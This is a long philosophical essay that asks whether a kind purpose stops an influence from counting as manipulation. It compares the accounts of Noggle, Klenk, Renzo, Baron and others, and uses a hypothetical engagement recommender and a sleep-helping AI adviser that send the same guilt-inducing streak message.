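# Whether a benevolent aim affects whether an influence counts as manipulation

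## What is being asked, and the words needed to ask it

Manipulation is a kind of influence that philosophers usually distinguish from both rational persuasion and coercion. Familiar examples are guilt trips, flattery, scaremongering and peer pressure, and calling someone's behaviour manipulative is normally a criticism. But people also use these methods out of kindness, as parents do with children, doctors with patients, and friends with one another. On one view, such influence is not manipulation, because it is meant for the person's good. On another, it is manipulation, though the kindness may excuse it.

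Two imaginary AI systems illustrate the disagreement. The feed is a recommender, software that picks each user's next video, and its developer built it to hold attention. The guide is an AI adviser built to help its users want less of what harms them. One person uses both, and she signed up for the guide because she was losing sleep to late-night watching. At 11:40 p.m. each system sends her the same message: "Your 12-day streak ends at midnight. Don't let your friends down." The feed's streak counts days on which she has watched something, so saving it means watching more, while the guide's counts nights on which she has put her phone away by midnight, so saving it means stopping. Her friends can see both streaks but would hardly notice if either one broke. Both messages therefore work in the same way, by making her feel a little guilt and a little dread of loss, though more of each than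 a broken streak deserves. Can one of these messages be manipulation and the other not?

Both systems resemble ones in use. Zhang (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describes ByteDance software that decides whether to send a user a notification and when to run its next check. In live tests it raised the number of days on which users were active by 0.2843% and cut the rate at which they switched notifications off by 1.9089%. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) calls the wording of such messages the least optimised of the four decisions behind a notification, the others being whom to reach, what to recommend and when to send. The guide is closer to the program documented in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024), which was meant to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25 and ran in a clinical trial from March to May 2024.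 Twice a day, a learning algorithm made a decision about prompts for each participant, and it learned to maximise engagement with the app. A system with a health purpose can therefore share both a technique and much of its immediate target with the feed.

### Between persuasion and coercion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing and she plans to do another. Reasoning with her has not worked, and he is unwilling to force her. The entry lists ten tactics he might try, including exaggerating the advantages of the choice he prefers, making Tonya feel guilty for preferring her own, nagging her until she gives in, and letting her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she goes ahead. All of these could reasonably be called manipulation, but the details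 matter. For example, if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative.

Irving first tried rational persuasion. *Manipulation* (Harrison, 2015), a review of a collection of essays on the subject, quotes the philosopher Moti Gorin's description of rational persuasion, which has three linked parts. The persuader acts on reasons that she believes support the behaviour. Her means, such as a sound argument, reliably connect with those reasons. The person she persuades ends up with the same reasons in mind. When Irving exaggerates, these links break, because Tonya is weighing advantages that he knows are smaller than he claims.

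In the same collection, Allen Wood says coercion takes away the choice or leaves no acceptable alternative, whereas manipulation makes alternatives less attractive without removing them. Irving's sulking makes Tonya's plan less attractive, but she can still carry it out. The user of the feed and the guide can likewise swipe the message away, so neither system coerces her. It is also hard to call the message rational persuasion. The guide could have given her a reason to stop by reminding her how little she slept last week, but it sent her a line about her friends instead.

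The borders of manipulation are not sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a physician makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it because refusing feels awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. They count this as manipulation; a heavy enough threat would make it coercion. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, is willing to treat coercion as a form of manipulation with force added, which is why the contrast between the two holds only "usually".

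Not every influence that falls between persuasion and coercion is manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to make an impression by means other than argument, and gives the interviewer almost no evidence of what they are like on an ordinary day, but it would be odd to call this manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may also seem fair, even if they teach a smoker nothing new. Contrasting manipulation with persuasion and coercion therefore narrows the search for a definition but does not provide one. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call the task of distinguishing manipulation from neighbouring kinds of influence the demarcation problem, and add that philosophers do not understand persuasion and coercion very well as types of influence either.

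This report sets aside two other uses of the word "manipulation". In debates about free will, it often means the wholesale reprogramming of a person by neurosurgeons or gods, which is far more extreme than a guilt trip. People also speak of manipulating a situation, as when a politician redraws a voting district or someone games a hospital's admission rules. This changes a person's circumstances but may leave her mind alone. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulating a situation to herding cattle and manipulating a person to riding a horse. He reserves the word for influence that works on a person "from the inside", as the message about the streak does.

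### Which influences are manipulation, and when is it wrong?

A theory of manipulation has to answer two questions: which influences are manipulation, and when and why manipulation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the identification question and the evaluation question.

A kind aim can enter at either point, and it is easy to miss which one a speaker means. Suppose two people agree that the guide did nothing wrong in sending its message. The first thinks it was not manipulation, given what the guide is for, while the second thinks it was manipulation but that a night's sleep justified it. They would let the guide do the same thing, but they disagree about identification. This matters in practice because the second person has a reason to ask whether a plain reminder would have worked as well, at least if manipulation counts against an act even when something else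 outweighs it. The first would need some other reason to ask.

Published views divide in the same way. Noggle describes a psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit the patient's own beliefs about what there is reason to do. He calls this therapy, not manipulation. Klenk says that parents manipulate small children when they get them to do things by whatever means work, without trying to show them the reasons, but he suspects that this is often permissible.

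How we define manipulation limits what we can say about whether it is wrong. If manipulation were every influence except rational persuasion and coercion, and if it were always wrong, then nobody could permissibly influence anyone except by argument, which few people would accept. If we defined manipulation as wrongful influence, we would settle the dispute in advance, because any benevolent aim that made an influence permissible would automatically stop it from being manipulation. Wood resists such definitions. He wants "manipulation" to pick out facts about a situation that can then give us reasons to condemn it or approve of it. Jongepier and Klenk give an example. If someone asks what is wrong with social media, "it can be manipulative" sounds like an informative answer, but it would explain much less if the word just meant "wrongful influence".

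Neither question is close to settled. Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book on manipulation in 2025, and the *Journal of Practical Ethics* planned two special issues around their disagreement, for September 2026 and March 2027 (De Marco and Davies, *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*). In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen disputes the common assumption that manipulation is inherently a moral problem. He argues that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for a person's autonomy, is present in every case. If he is right, calling the guide's message manipulation is not yet a criticism of it. Most of what follows still concerns whether an influence is manipulation, because a kind aim can excuse manipulation only if manipulation occurred.

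### Four things people call a good aim

The phrase "a good aim" is part of the trouble, because it covers at least four things. Suppose a man has had a cough for a month and won't see a doctor. His friend thinks there is perhaps one chance in a hundred that it's serious, but she wants him to get it checked. So she tells him that a cough like his turns out to be cancer half the time. He gets frightened and makes an appointment.

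Her ultimate purpose is his health, and from here on "benevolent aim" will refer only to this kind of purpose. It is separate from the effect she intends to have on his mind, which is to make him believe a false figure and be more afraid than the risk merits. She also doesn't believe this state of mind is warranted, since she thinks a sensible person in his position would be mildly concerned. The result is also separate from her purpose, and she doesn't control it. The doctor may find something early enough to treat, or may find nothing after the man has spent three weeks lying awake.

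These four can vary separately. Suppose his sister has misread an article and believes the figure of one half. She says the same words with the same purpose, and he ends up with the same false belief, but she is trying to tell him the truth and thinks his fear fits the facts. Or suppose the owner of a private clinic, who wants the fee, gives him the correct figure of one in a hundred and says nothing more. The owner has no benevolent aim but isn't trying to give him a false belief or an exaggerated fear.

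An influencer can also be wrong in believing that a state of mind is warranted. Klenk discusses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father, Mike, thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. He repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows that this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she ought to. She cancels the trip. Mike sincerely believes the guilt is warranted, but an outsider might well think that a grown woman needn't feel guilty about this at all. Does his sincerity settle whether he manipulated her, or does that depend on how much guilt is actually appropriate? Werner (2024) argues that in accounts centred on the influencer, it must matter whether the influencer's beliefs about the other person's ideal state are valid.

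An influence can also have mixed results. Harrison describes another of Barnhill's cases, in which a nurse flirts with a patient to get him to take his medicine. Taking the medicine is likely to be good for him, but being a patient who takes it only when a nurse flirts with him is not.

The guide has a benevolent aim because its developer built it to help. That leaves the other three questions open: whether anyone meant the user to feel guiltier than a streak deserves, whether anyone thought that much guilt appropriate, and whether she sleeps any better. The feed has no benevolent aim, though it may happen to do some good, if an hour of videos is what a lonely person needed that night. The word "aim" needs some care when applied to software. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) observes that a recommender which maximises engagement does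 not influence people by accident, whether or not it has intentions. Whose aim should count in such a case is a separate question.

### Four tests

Philosophers have proposed several tests for manipulation, and a kind aim matters differently in each. On an intention-based account, an influencer manipulates someone only if the influencer is trying to cause something faulty in the person's mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the situation. On an indifference account, an influencer manipulates someone by choosing a method without caring whether it shows the person good reasons. On a process-based account, an influence is manipulative because of how it works, for instance by staying hidden, bypassing reason or applying pressure. On an effect-based account, an influence is manipulative because of what it does to the person, such as leading them into an actual mistake or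 leaving them worse off.

Jongepier and Klenk divide accounts of manipulation a little differently, into outcome, process and norm views. Their norm views include both the intention-based and the indifference accounts, since each defines manipulation as influence that violates a standard, either for the influenced person's beliefs and feelings or for the influencer's own conduct. There may also be no single correct test. In his book, Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble the clear cases to varying degrees but have no single feature in common, and he finds no sharp line where manipulation stops.

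## Asking what the influencer is trying to do to the person's mind

The best-known intention-based account comes from Noggle's 1996 paper, *Manipulative Actions*. Noggle pictures a person's beliefs, desires and emotions as levers, each with an ideal setting. For Noggle, acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers away from those settings. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this the most influential account of manipulation, although he rejects it.

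According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ideals are that a belief should be true, attention should not dwell on something that matters little to the choice at hand, and an emotion should suit the situation. Noggle's cases, several of which the thesis *Manipulation and Influence* discusses, show influencers trying to lead people away from these ideals. A swindler posing as a police officer investigating a dishonest bank teller asks a woman to withdraw her life savings, which he then takes. He is trying to give her a false belief. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Both statements are true, but Satan wants hunger to distract Christ from everything that matters more. Iago works on Othello's jealousy and anger until Othello murders Desdemona, who has done nothing to deserve either emotion.

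An influencer who tries and fails has still acted manipulatively, as Satan does when he tempts Christ and Christ resists. Where nobody is trying, there is no manipulation, even if the result is the same. Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, imagines a maid who accidentally leaves Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room, so that Othello concludes his wife is unfaithful. The maid has manipulated nobody, whereas Iago manipulates Othello by using the same handkerchief to produce the same belief.

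On this account, emotional appeals are not manipulative in themselves. Someone who finds a spider with a deadly bite in her bed ought to be terrified, and a friend who points it out is not manipulating her. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, gives the example of Churchill's wartime speeches, many of which were meant to stir the emotions. It would be implausible to call them manipulative for that reason.

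### Bad reasons, and reasons the persuader does not share

Claudia Mills reached a similar view in 1995 by thinking about politics. She says a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, and judges them by whether they work. A candidate can fairly argue that his rival's plans would hurt the economy, but if he says they would make it collapse, and knows they wouldn't, he is manipulating voters.

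Mills's version does not easily account for manipulation by omission. *Manipulation and Influence* describes two colleagues, Bill and Ben, who are both in line for a promotion, though only Bill knows it. Bill gives Ben several good reasons to resign: his commute is long, the management is poor, and it's a good time to retrain. Ben resigns and Bill gets the job. Mills can't easily say that Bill manipulated Ben, because the reasons were good and she denies that we normally have to present both sides of a question. Noggle's longer list of ideals fits the case better, because Bill is trying to keep Ben's attention on the commute and off the promotion. That would remain true if Bill wanted only to spare Ben a job that would make him miserable, since he would still know that Ben ought to weigh the promotion.

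Keith Dowding, a political theorist, asks what conditions persuasion must meet for us to be sure it is neither coercive nor manipulative. As Noggle summarises his 2016 and 2018 papers, the persuader must offer the reasons that convinced her, and must want to find the truth or reach a real agreement more than she wants to win. If she appeals to an emotion, she must feel it herself, and for the reasons she gives. Suppose a politician fears immigration because new citizens may vote for the other party, and he gets voters to share his fear by presenting immigrants as likely criminals. His fear is genuine, but he breaks the last condition because he feels it for a different reason from the one he gives voters.

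Dowding's conditions are meant to guarantee that an influence is not manipulative, but they don't show that every influence that fails them is manipulative. Suppose an atheist doctor reminds a devout patient that his faith tells him to look after his body. That reason doesn't move the doctor herself, so she fails the first condition. But she may think it's a good reason for someone with his beliefs, in which case she isn't trying to lead him astray.

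### Why a kind purpose does not cancel the intention

The friend who exaggerates the coughing man's risk of cancer to one half is trying to give him a belief and a fear that, by her own standards, both fall short of the ideal. On Noggle's account, that is enough for her to be acting manipulatively, even though she wants him to have the false belief for the sake of his health.

It's hard to see how she could reply that the false belief was only a side effect of getting him to a doctor. He wouldn't go when he thought the cough was nothing, and her plan works only if he believes her. The false belief is her means of getting him there, and people intend the means they choose as well as their ends.

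A selfish purpose makes no difference either. The clinic owner who gives the man the correct figure because he wants the fee is not manipulating him. Klenk finds this kind of result hard to accept. He describes a politician who wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting the environment, though she doesn't care about it herself. This seems manipulative to Klenk, but the voters' beliefs about the environment are well founded, and she wants them to be. Perhaps the case seems manipulative because we imagine that she also lets people think she cares. If so, she is trying to give them a false belief about herself, and Noggle's account does count that as manipulation. If she tells them that she only wants their votes, it is much less clear that she manipulates anyone.

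Another of Klenk's objections is more directly about kindness. The manager of a school cafeteria knows that children take more of whatever he puts in certain places, so he puts the healthy food there. Klenk thinks this is arguably manipulation, even though the manager isn't trying to cause a faulty state of mind. He wants the children to eat salad, and he would presumably be just as pleased if they chose it after careful thought. If they choose it for no good reason, that is at most a side effect he accepts.

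A defender of Noggle could deny that the manager manipulates anyone. She could even say that he improves the children's attention, if they notice salad less than they should. On this second defence, his good will matters indirectly. A manager who wants the children to be healthy probably believes that salad deserves more attention, whereas one who gives the best spot to crisps because they earn more probably doesn't believe that about crisps. But the first manager escapes the charge of manipulation because of his belief, and he could hold it without caring about the children.

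Some well-meant influences also seem manipulative even though the influencer doesn't intend any false belief or misplaced emotion. A wife might truthfully tell her husband that she will sulk until he sees a doctor. He believes her and dreads the sulking about as much as it deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such pressure as a serious problem for accounts like Noggle's. In his later Mistake Account, published in 2025, Noggle tries to deal with it by treating a weak-willed choice as a further kind of mistake.

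### Why a sincere belief can

Noggle's definition doesn't specify whose ideals count. Klenk takes him to mean the influencer's ideals for the other person, so that manipulation, like deception, depends on what the influencer is trying to do. Someone who gives a stranger the wrong directions because he misremembers the road has not deceived her, since he was trying to tell her the truth. This reading also lets us identify manipulation without first settling which emotions really are fitting. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, on which the influencer's opinion does not decide whether a belief or a feeling is faulty.

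Two of Renzo's cases illustrate how manipulation can depend on the influencer's sincerity. In the first, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, though Al knows there is no bomb. In the second, Al gives her the same evidence, but he believes it and was not careless in gathering it. In both cases, Clint is innocent and Bianca reasonably thinks she has a duty to kill him. She couldn't tell the two situations apart. But Renzo holds that Al manipulates her only in the first case, because he means to mislead her only in that one.

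In the second case, Al believes what he tells Bianca about the bomb, so on an intention-based account he is not manipulating her. His motive need not be any better than in the first case. He could still dislike Clint and be delighted to have an excuse to get rid of him.

The man's sister, who honestly believes the false figure she gives him, is in the same position. Mike, the father who made his daughter feel guilty about visiting New York, didn't manipulate her either if he really believed she ought to feel as guilty as he made her feel. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether he was right.

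### The zealot and the feed designer

This result is easy to accept for the sister, who has made an innocent mistake about a number, but harder to accept in other cases. Suppose a preacher is certain that anyone who leaves his church will burn in hell forever. A girl of seventeen is thinking of leaving, and every evening he describes the fire to her until she is too frightened to leave. By his standards, her terror is not excessive and may even be too mild. So if his own ideals are the ones that count, he is not manipulating her, and the more extreme his convictions are, the more he can do to her without manipulating her.

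Some of the discomfort goes away when we look at what zealots tend to do. The preacher has to be sincere about each thing he tries to make the girl think or feel, not just about hell. Suppose he tells her a story he invented about a boy who left the church and died screaming that he could see the flames. He believes the doctrine, but he wants her to believe a story he knows is false. That is manipulation on Noggle's account, and on Mills's too, since he knows he is giving her a bad reason for a conclusion he accepts. Dowding's conditions exclude it as well, because the story can't be what convinced the preacher.

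This leaves the preacher who honestly describes what he expects to happen. One could say he does the girl terrible harm without manipulating her, just as a doctor might harm a patient by sincerely recommending a useless operation. On this view, I'd be misdescribing him if I called him a manipulator only to say how bad the harm was.

A critic can answer that this leaves out the girl's side, because someone is using terror to control her, whatever he believes. But that critic is preferring a different test, either an objective standard for her fear or a requirement that the preacher take more care over whether his beliefs are true.

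Suppose a designer who works on the feed sincerely believes that more viewing is good for people. He has read letters from lonely users who say the videos keep them company, and he thinks most people would be happier watching for another hour a day. He writes the message that tells a user not to let her friends down by breaking her streak. Unlike the developer who only wants to hold her attention, he has a benevolent aim. Does his sincerity keep the message from being manipulative?

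He believes that viewing is good for her, but his message works by making her feel guilty. If he knows that her friends would hardly notice a broken streak, he is trying to make her feel guiltier than he thinks she should, so he is manipulating her for what he believes is her own good. That puts him in the position of the friend who exaggerates the risk of cancer. He would be in the sister's position only if he believed that her friends really do mind.

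The designer may also have no view about whether the guilt is deserved. Perhaps he tried ten wordings and kept the one that brought the most people back. Klenk points out that accounts like Noggle's leave it unclear whether a manipulator must aim at a faulty state of mind as such, or only at a particular state of mind that happens to be faulty. If a manipulator must aim at the fault, this designer is not one, because he never considered whether the guilt was deserved.

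Messages with several authors raise a further difficulty. Noggle observes that dozens of people may work on one campaign advertisement and may disagree about whether the reasons it gives are any good. An account that depends on what the influencer believes needs a way to decide whose view counts. It could be the view of the majority, of whoever makes the final decision, or of the person who delivers the message.

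### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

Renzo's own definition, in a 2025 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to act on reasons so that she falls short. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or she may do it for the wrong reason. His 2021 paper has an office example of each. You might play on a colleague's insecurity to get him to oppose an anti-discrimination policy, or you might get him to support the policy, but only because it will impress his boss.

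The second possibility matters a great deal for benevolent influence, because someone who influences a person for that person's own good is usually trying to get them to do something there is good reason to do. Renzo's definition can still count this as manipulation, whereas a kind aim combined with good judgement would nearly always rule manipulation out if it had to lead someone to the wrong act. The man with the cough had a reason to see a doctor, even if the risk was small. But he went because he thought the risk was one half, and his friend meant him to go for that reason.

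Renzo stresses that a manipulator uses the other person's thinking. Drugging someone or hitting him on the head would also stop him from acting on his reasons, but neither is manipulation. When Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy painting his aunt's fence, his friends decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting it, which is sensible given what Tom has led them to believe. In the same way, a man who takes medical risks seriously is easier to frighten with a false figure than one who never listens to anybody.

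It is less clear what makes a reason the wrong one. Supporting the policy may impress the boss, and a person has some reason to want that. If any true but minor consideration can be a wrong reason, then a mother who gets her son to brush his teeth by mentioning how pleased his grandmother will be may be manipulating him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the general worry that reasons can be moral or prudential, objective or subjective, so an account that defines manipulation by our response to reasons has to specify which kind. Noggle's account is easier to apply here, because the mother manipulates her son only if she is trying to make him care more about his grandmother's pleasure than she thinks he should.

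The two accounts also differ when a belief meant to be false turns out to be true. Suppose that, unknown to the friend, half of all men with this man's medical history and cough do have cancer. She tried to give him a false belief but accidentally gave him a true one. On Noggle's account, she still acted manipulatively because she tried to mislead him. Renzo's 2021 definition requires an actual mismatch between the reasons a person seems to have and the reasons he does have. There is no mismatch here, so on that definition she tried to manipulate him but failed.

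### Imposing an end on someone who already has it

Renzo argues that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator uses another person's ability to act on reasons as a means to the manipulator's own ends. He thinks this applies even to a benevolent influencer who wants only what the other person wants. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replies that she still imposes an end on the other person, namely that he should get what he is after. She makes his happiness her end, but she doesn't treat him as free to decide whether and how to pursue his own ends.

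This seems right for the man with the cough. He presumably wanted to be healthy, but he had decided not to see a doctor, and his friend overrode that decision by giving him false information.

The encyclopedia gives a harder case, in which Tonya has decided, freely and after thinking about it, to leave an abusive partner. Now she is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Since leaving was her own choice, it is unclear what he is imposing on her. One possible answer is that he imposes his judgment that her earlier decision is truly hers and her present doubts are a lapse. He is very probably right, but she may have changed her mind, and he has not left it to her to say whether she has. Another possible answer is that he imposes the method, since she didn't choose to have him frighten her into staying away. Renzo's reply covers this too, because it applies to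 how people pursue their ends as well as whether they do.

The woman who uses the guide is in a similar position at 11:40 p.m. She signed up because she wanted to stop watching late at night, so that goal did not come from the guide's developer. But by asking for help with her sleep, she did not agree to feel guilty about friends who don't mind, so if the message imposes anything on her, it is the guilt.

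Suppose, finally, that Tonya had expected to have doubts and told Irving, "If I start talking about going back, say whatever you have to." She has then chosen the end and let him choose the means. If he tells her a frightening lie, he still manipulates her on Noggle's account, because he is trying to give her a false belief and the account has no exception for people who requested the influence. But it is harder to say what end he is imposing on her, unless her doubts that night amount to withdrawing her request.

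## Asking whether the influencer cares about giving good reasons

An intention-based account may imply that the designer who tried ten wordings didn't manipulate anyone, because he never asked whether a user ought to feel guilty about her streak. But one might think the message is manipulative precisely because he never asked. Several philosophers have developed this idea. They still define manipulation by the influencer's state of mind, but they require a lack of concern for giving good reasons rather than an intention to lead anyone astray.

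### Wanting one's way and not minding how

In a 2014 paper, Marcia Baron argues that "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough for manipulation. The manipulator aims to get another person to do what she wants, and is reckless about how she does it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron adds that the manipulator needn't be aware of this intention. Suppose a man who wants a loan from his brother brings up their late mother because he has noticed that this softens his brother. He doesn't care whether his brother ends up feeling more grief or duty than he should, though he isn't trying to make that happen.

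Baron's view fits the way people apologise. "I didn't mean to step on your foot" is a good excuse, but "I didn't mean to manipulate you" sounds strange, because it's hard to see how anyone could manipulate a person without trying to get something from them. "I didn't realise I was manipulating you" sounds much better. In one case in *Manipulation and Influence*, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks about Gretel's choice until she gives in. When a friend accuses him of manipulating Gretel, he denies it, but after some discussion he agrees and apologises. He had wanted his own way all along but hadn't noticed what he was doing to get it.

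In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. As Manne tells the story, it is plausible both that the gifts are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. Or she may have the intention but hide it from herself, in which case her case shows only that manipulators can lack self-knowledge. Noggle's 1996 account faces a further difficulty, because Joan thinks her relatives neglect her and so may also think they deserve to feel guilty. If she does, and her own standards are the ones that count, she isn't trying to make them feel anything inappropriate, consciously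 or otherwise. Baron can still say that Joan wants their attention and is reckless about how she gets it.

*Manipulation and Influence* keeps Noggle's ideals but tries to count reckless influence as manipulation too. A busy waiter tells a customer that the vegetable soup is vegan, without knowing or caring whether it is, and it turns out to contain butter. He isn't lying, since for all he knows the soup is vegan. The thesis compares him to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a bullshitter, someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Under its revised definition, someone who intentionally influences a person manipulates her unless he also intends her not to fall short of the ideals he holds for her.

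Recklessness about method is different from trying to influence people too much. In an earlier paper (2003), Baron treated manipulativeness as a vice of excess, at the opposite extreme from letting a drunk friend drive home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person may keep giving someone good arguments after she has asked him to stop. He is trying to influence her too much, but he doesn't seem to be manipulating her.

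### Pressure and provoked anger

Michael Klenk reaches a view like Baron's by collecting cases that Noggle's account seems to miss. In one, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he made. In another, Taylor hates drinking but joins in because he needs his cheap room in a hard-drinking fraternity house. In a third, a politician makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents, expecting their anger to put off undecided voters. Their anger is reasonable, so he doesn't seem to be trying to give them an inappropriate emotion. Klenk also includes the insincere environmental politician and the manager of the school cafeteria.

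These cases are not equally strong. Nobody in Taylor's story does anything to make him drink, so it has a manipulator only if we imagine a housemate who pressures him. Noggle could say that the sexist politician wants his opponents to dwell on an insult when they should attend to something more important. Mark's case is harder to explain away. If he means his threat, Carola's belief is true, her alarm is appropriate, and she isn't weak-willed if she eats a bad lunch to stop her husband from hurting himself.

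One could add a rule for influencers, such as a rule against insincerity, to Noggle's ideals for the people they influence. Klenk thinks the new rule would make those ideals redundant. He imagines a second cafeteria manager who wants the children to choose their food for bad reasons, and finds this manager no more manipulative than the one who just wants them to eat salad. I'm not sure everyone will agree, since the second manager sounds sinister. But if Klenk is right, intending to cause a fault in someone's thinking doesn't make an influence any more manipulative.

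### Careless, negligent, indifferent

Klenk thinks all these influencers choose a method because it works, and whether it reveals good reasons to the other person doesn't guide their choice. A method "reveals reasons", in his sense, if it makes a person more likely to do what she has reason to do because she recognises that reason. An argument can do this, but so can a picture or a display of emotion, as when a friend's scream alerts someone to the deadly spider in her bed.

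Klenk has stated the view in several ways. In Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation*, manipulation is careless influence, and the definition has two parts:

1. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls manipulation negligent influence. It proposes that an influence is manipulative if the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed reasons. By this test, the environmental politician manipulates voters, because she would have used her arguments even if they had revealed no reasons to voters, so long as they won votes.

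Taken literally, the test also counts honest mistakes as manipulation. Suppose a doctor draws a chart to help a patient understand his options, but the patient can't read charts and is too embarrassed to tell her. Her method didn't reveal reasons to him, but she didn't know that. It would be strange to call her a manipulator. The definition in terms of carelessness gives a better answer, since she cared whether the chart would help him understand.

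Klenk worries about a different case, in which you can influence Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs, which always reveal reasons to him. Under the test, you could then never count as manipulating him, and Klenk thinks that must be wrong. He therefore adds the condition that whatever method the influencer had chosen would have to reveal reasons. But it isn't clear how this helps, because any proof you sent Spock would meet that condition too.

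Klenk (2024) later replaces carelessness with indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" had made people think of someone lazy, whereas a schemer may plan every detail. He now counts an influence as manipulative if the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of method. The influence must have a function, such as keeping subscribers from cancelling, but nobody has to intend it, so he can apply the view to software.

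This version may be stricter than the one about carelessness. Suppose a nurse has two leaflets about a vaccine. She hopes people will learn something from whichever she hands out, but she picks the one that got more people vaccinated, without asking why it did. She has some regard for whether they learn anything, but that hope plays no part in her choice, and Klenk now says revealing reasons must play a decisive role.

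### The devoted daughter and the man with the poster

Caring about a person's welfare is different from caring whether she sees good reasons. The parents whom Klenk counts as manipulators often care about their children's reasons, in that they want their children to do what is really best for them, but they don't care whether their method reveals those reasons. Klenk says the same of well-meaning policymakers.

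Suppose a woman's father keeps forgetting his blood-pressure tablets. She explains what they do, but he still forgets. She cries, which works for a day. Then she gets her small son to draw Grandpa in a hospital bed, and she puts the drawing on the fridge. Her father takes his tablets every morning after that, so she leaves the drawing up. She hasn't tried to make him believe anything false, and she doesn't think he is more frightened than he should be, so Noggle's account would probably not count this as manipulation. On Klenk's view she manipulates him, because she would have used anything that got him to take the tablets.

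The drawing might reveal a reason by reminding her father why his health matters, but that isn't why she kept it. More surprisingly, if she tried Monday's explanation only because it seemed most likely to work, then she was also manipulating her father when she truthfully told him what his tablets were for. Klenk accepts this result for the environmental politician. It is harder to accept for the daughter, I suspect partly because we think better of her motives.

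If her father had dementia and couldn't follow an explanation, she might very much wish that he could see the reasons, and use the drawing only because nothing else would reach him. Klenk doesn't seem to make an exception for this, since he makes none for parents whose children are too young to grasp reasons well. But in a similar case of his own, Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, and the only sources Bart trusts favour Donald Trump, so Kelly appeals to Bart's belief that anyone associated with donkeys deserves his vote. Klenk is unsure whether this is manipulation, even though Kelly doesn't appeal to donkeys in order to reveal the real reasons for voting for Biden.

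But self-interest needn't make an influence manipulative. Klenk describes a marketer who puts up a poster listing the actual benefits of a new medicine. The marketer can avoid manipulating readers without caring about their lives. Klenk uses the case against the rival view that an influencer manipulates someone if he doesn't care whether the change he wants is reasonable for that person. That view, he says, would count only altruistic or mutually beneficial influence as non-manipulative, and it would be odd if nobody could honestly sell things to strangers.

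But the marketer avoids manipulation only if the need to be informative limits which methods he will use. If he chose the facts because they sold more medicine than a picture of a beach, he is in the same position as the environmental politician. So we should imagine that he would refuse the picture even if it sold more, perhaps because he takes pride in plain advertising or because he fears the regulator. Klenk is less clear about fear as a motive. A frightened marketer would pass the test of whether he would have switched methods, but Klenk also says that a manipulator never treats revealing reasons as an end in itself, and a man who informs people only to avoid a fine doesn't treat it that way either.

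Klenk asks the same question about Headspace, a meditation app that sends users messages called "Mindful Moments". Would the designers have chosen these messages even if the messages had not shown users any reason to be mindful? If the designers would have sent them anyway to increase use of the app, the messages are manipulative, however good meditation is for users.

### Putting on a record

Suppose your flatmate comes home miserable, and you put on a record that always cheers her up. You want her to feel better and choose the music because it works, without considering whether it shows her any reason to be cheerful. You therefore seem to meet both of Klenk's conditions for manipulation, though hardly anyone would say you had manipulated her.

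In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) objects to Moti Gorin's view that an influence is manipulative if it uses means that don't reliably track reasons. He argues that a friendly pat on the shoulder for a colleague having a difficult time isn't manipulative, and that much ordinary influence isn't supposed to track reasons.

Klenk could reply that feelings can reveal reasons too. A pat on the shoulder may show the colleague that somebody is on her side, which is a good reason to be less discouraged. The record may remind your flatmate that one bad day isn't her whole life. This reply works if you chose the music at least partly to remind her of that, but people who put on a cheerful record usually just want to cheer someone up.

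Klenk's other reply is to accept that you manipulated her but deny that you did anything wrong. He gives the same answer to the general complaint that his definition covers too much, including a great deal of ordinary buying and selling. He doesn't treat "manipulative" as a criticism, and he says that lovers may legitimately manipulate each other. The reply is consistent, but it means that showing an influence to be manipulative in Klenk's sense is not yet much of an objection to it. In 2024, Klenk listed the danger of covering too much as an unsolved problem, at least for AI systems that generate text and images.

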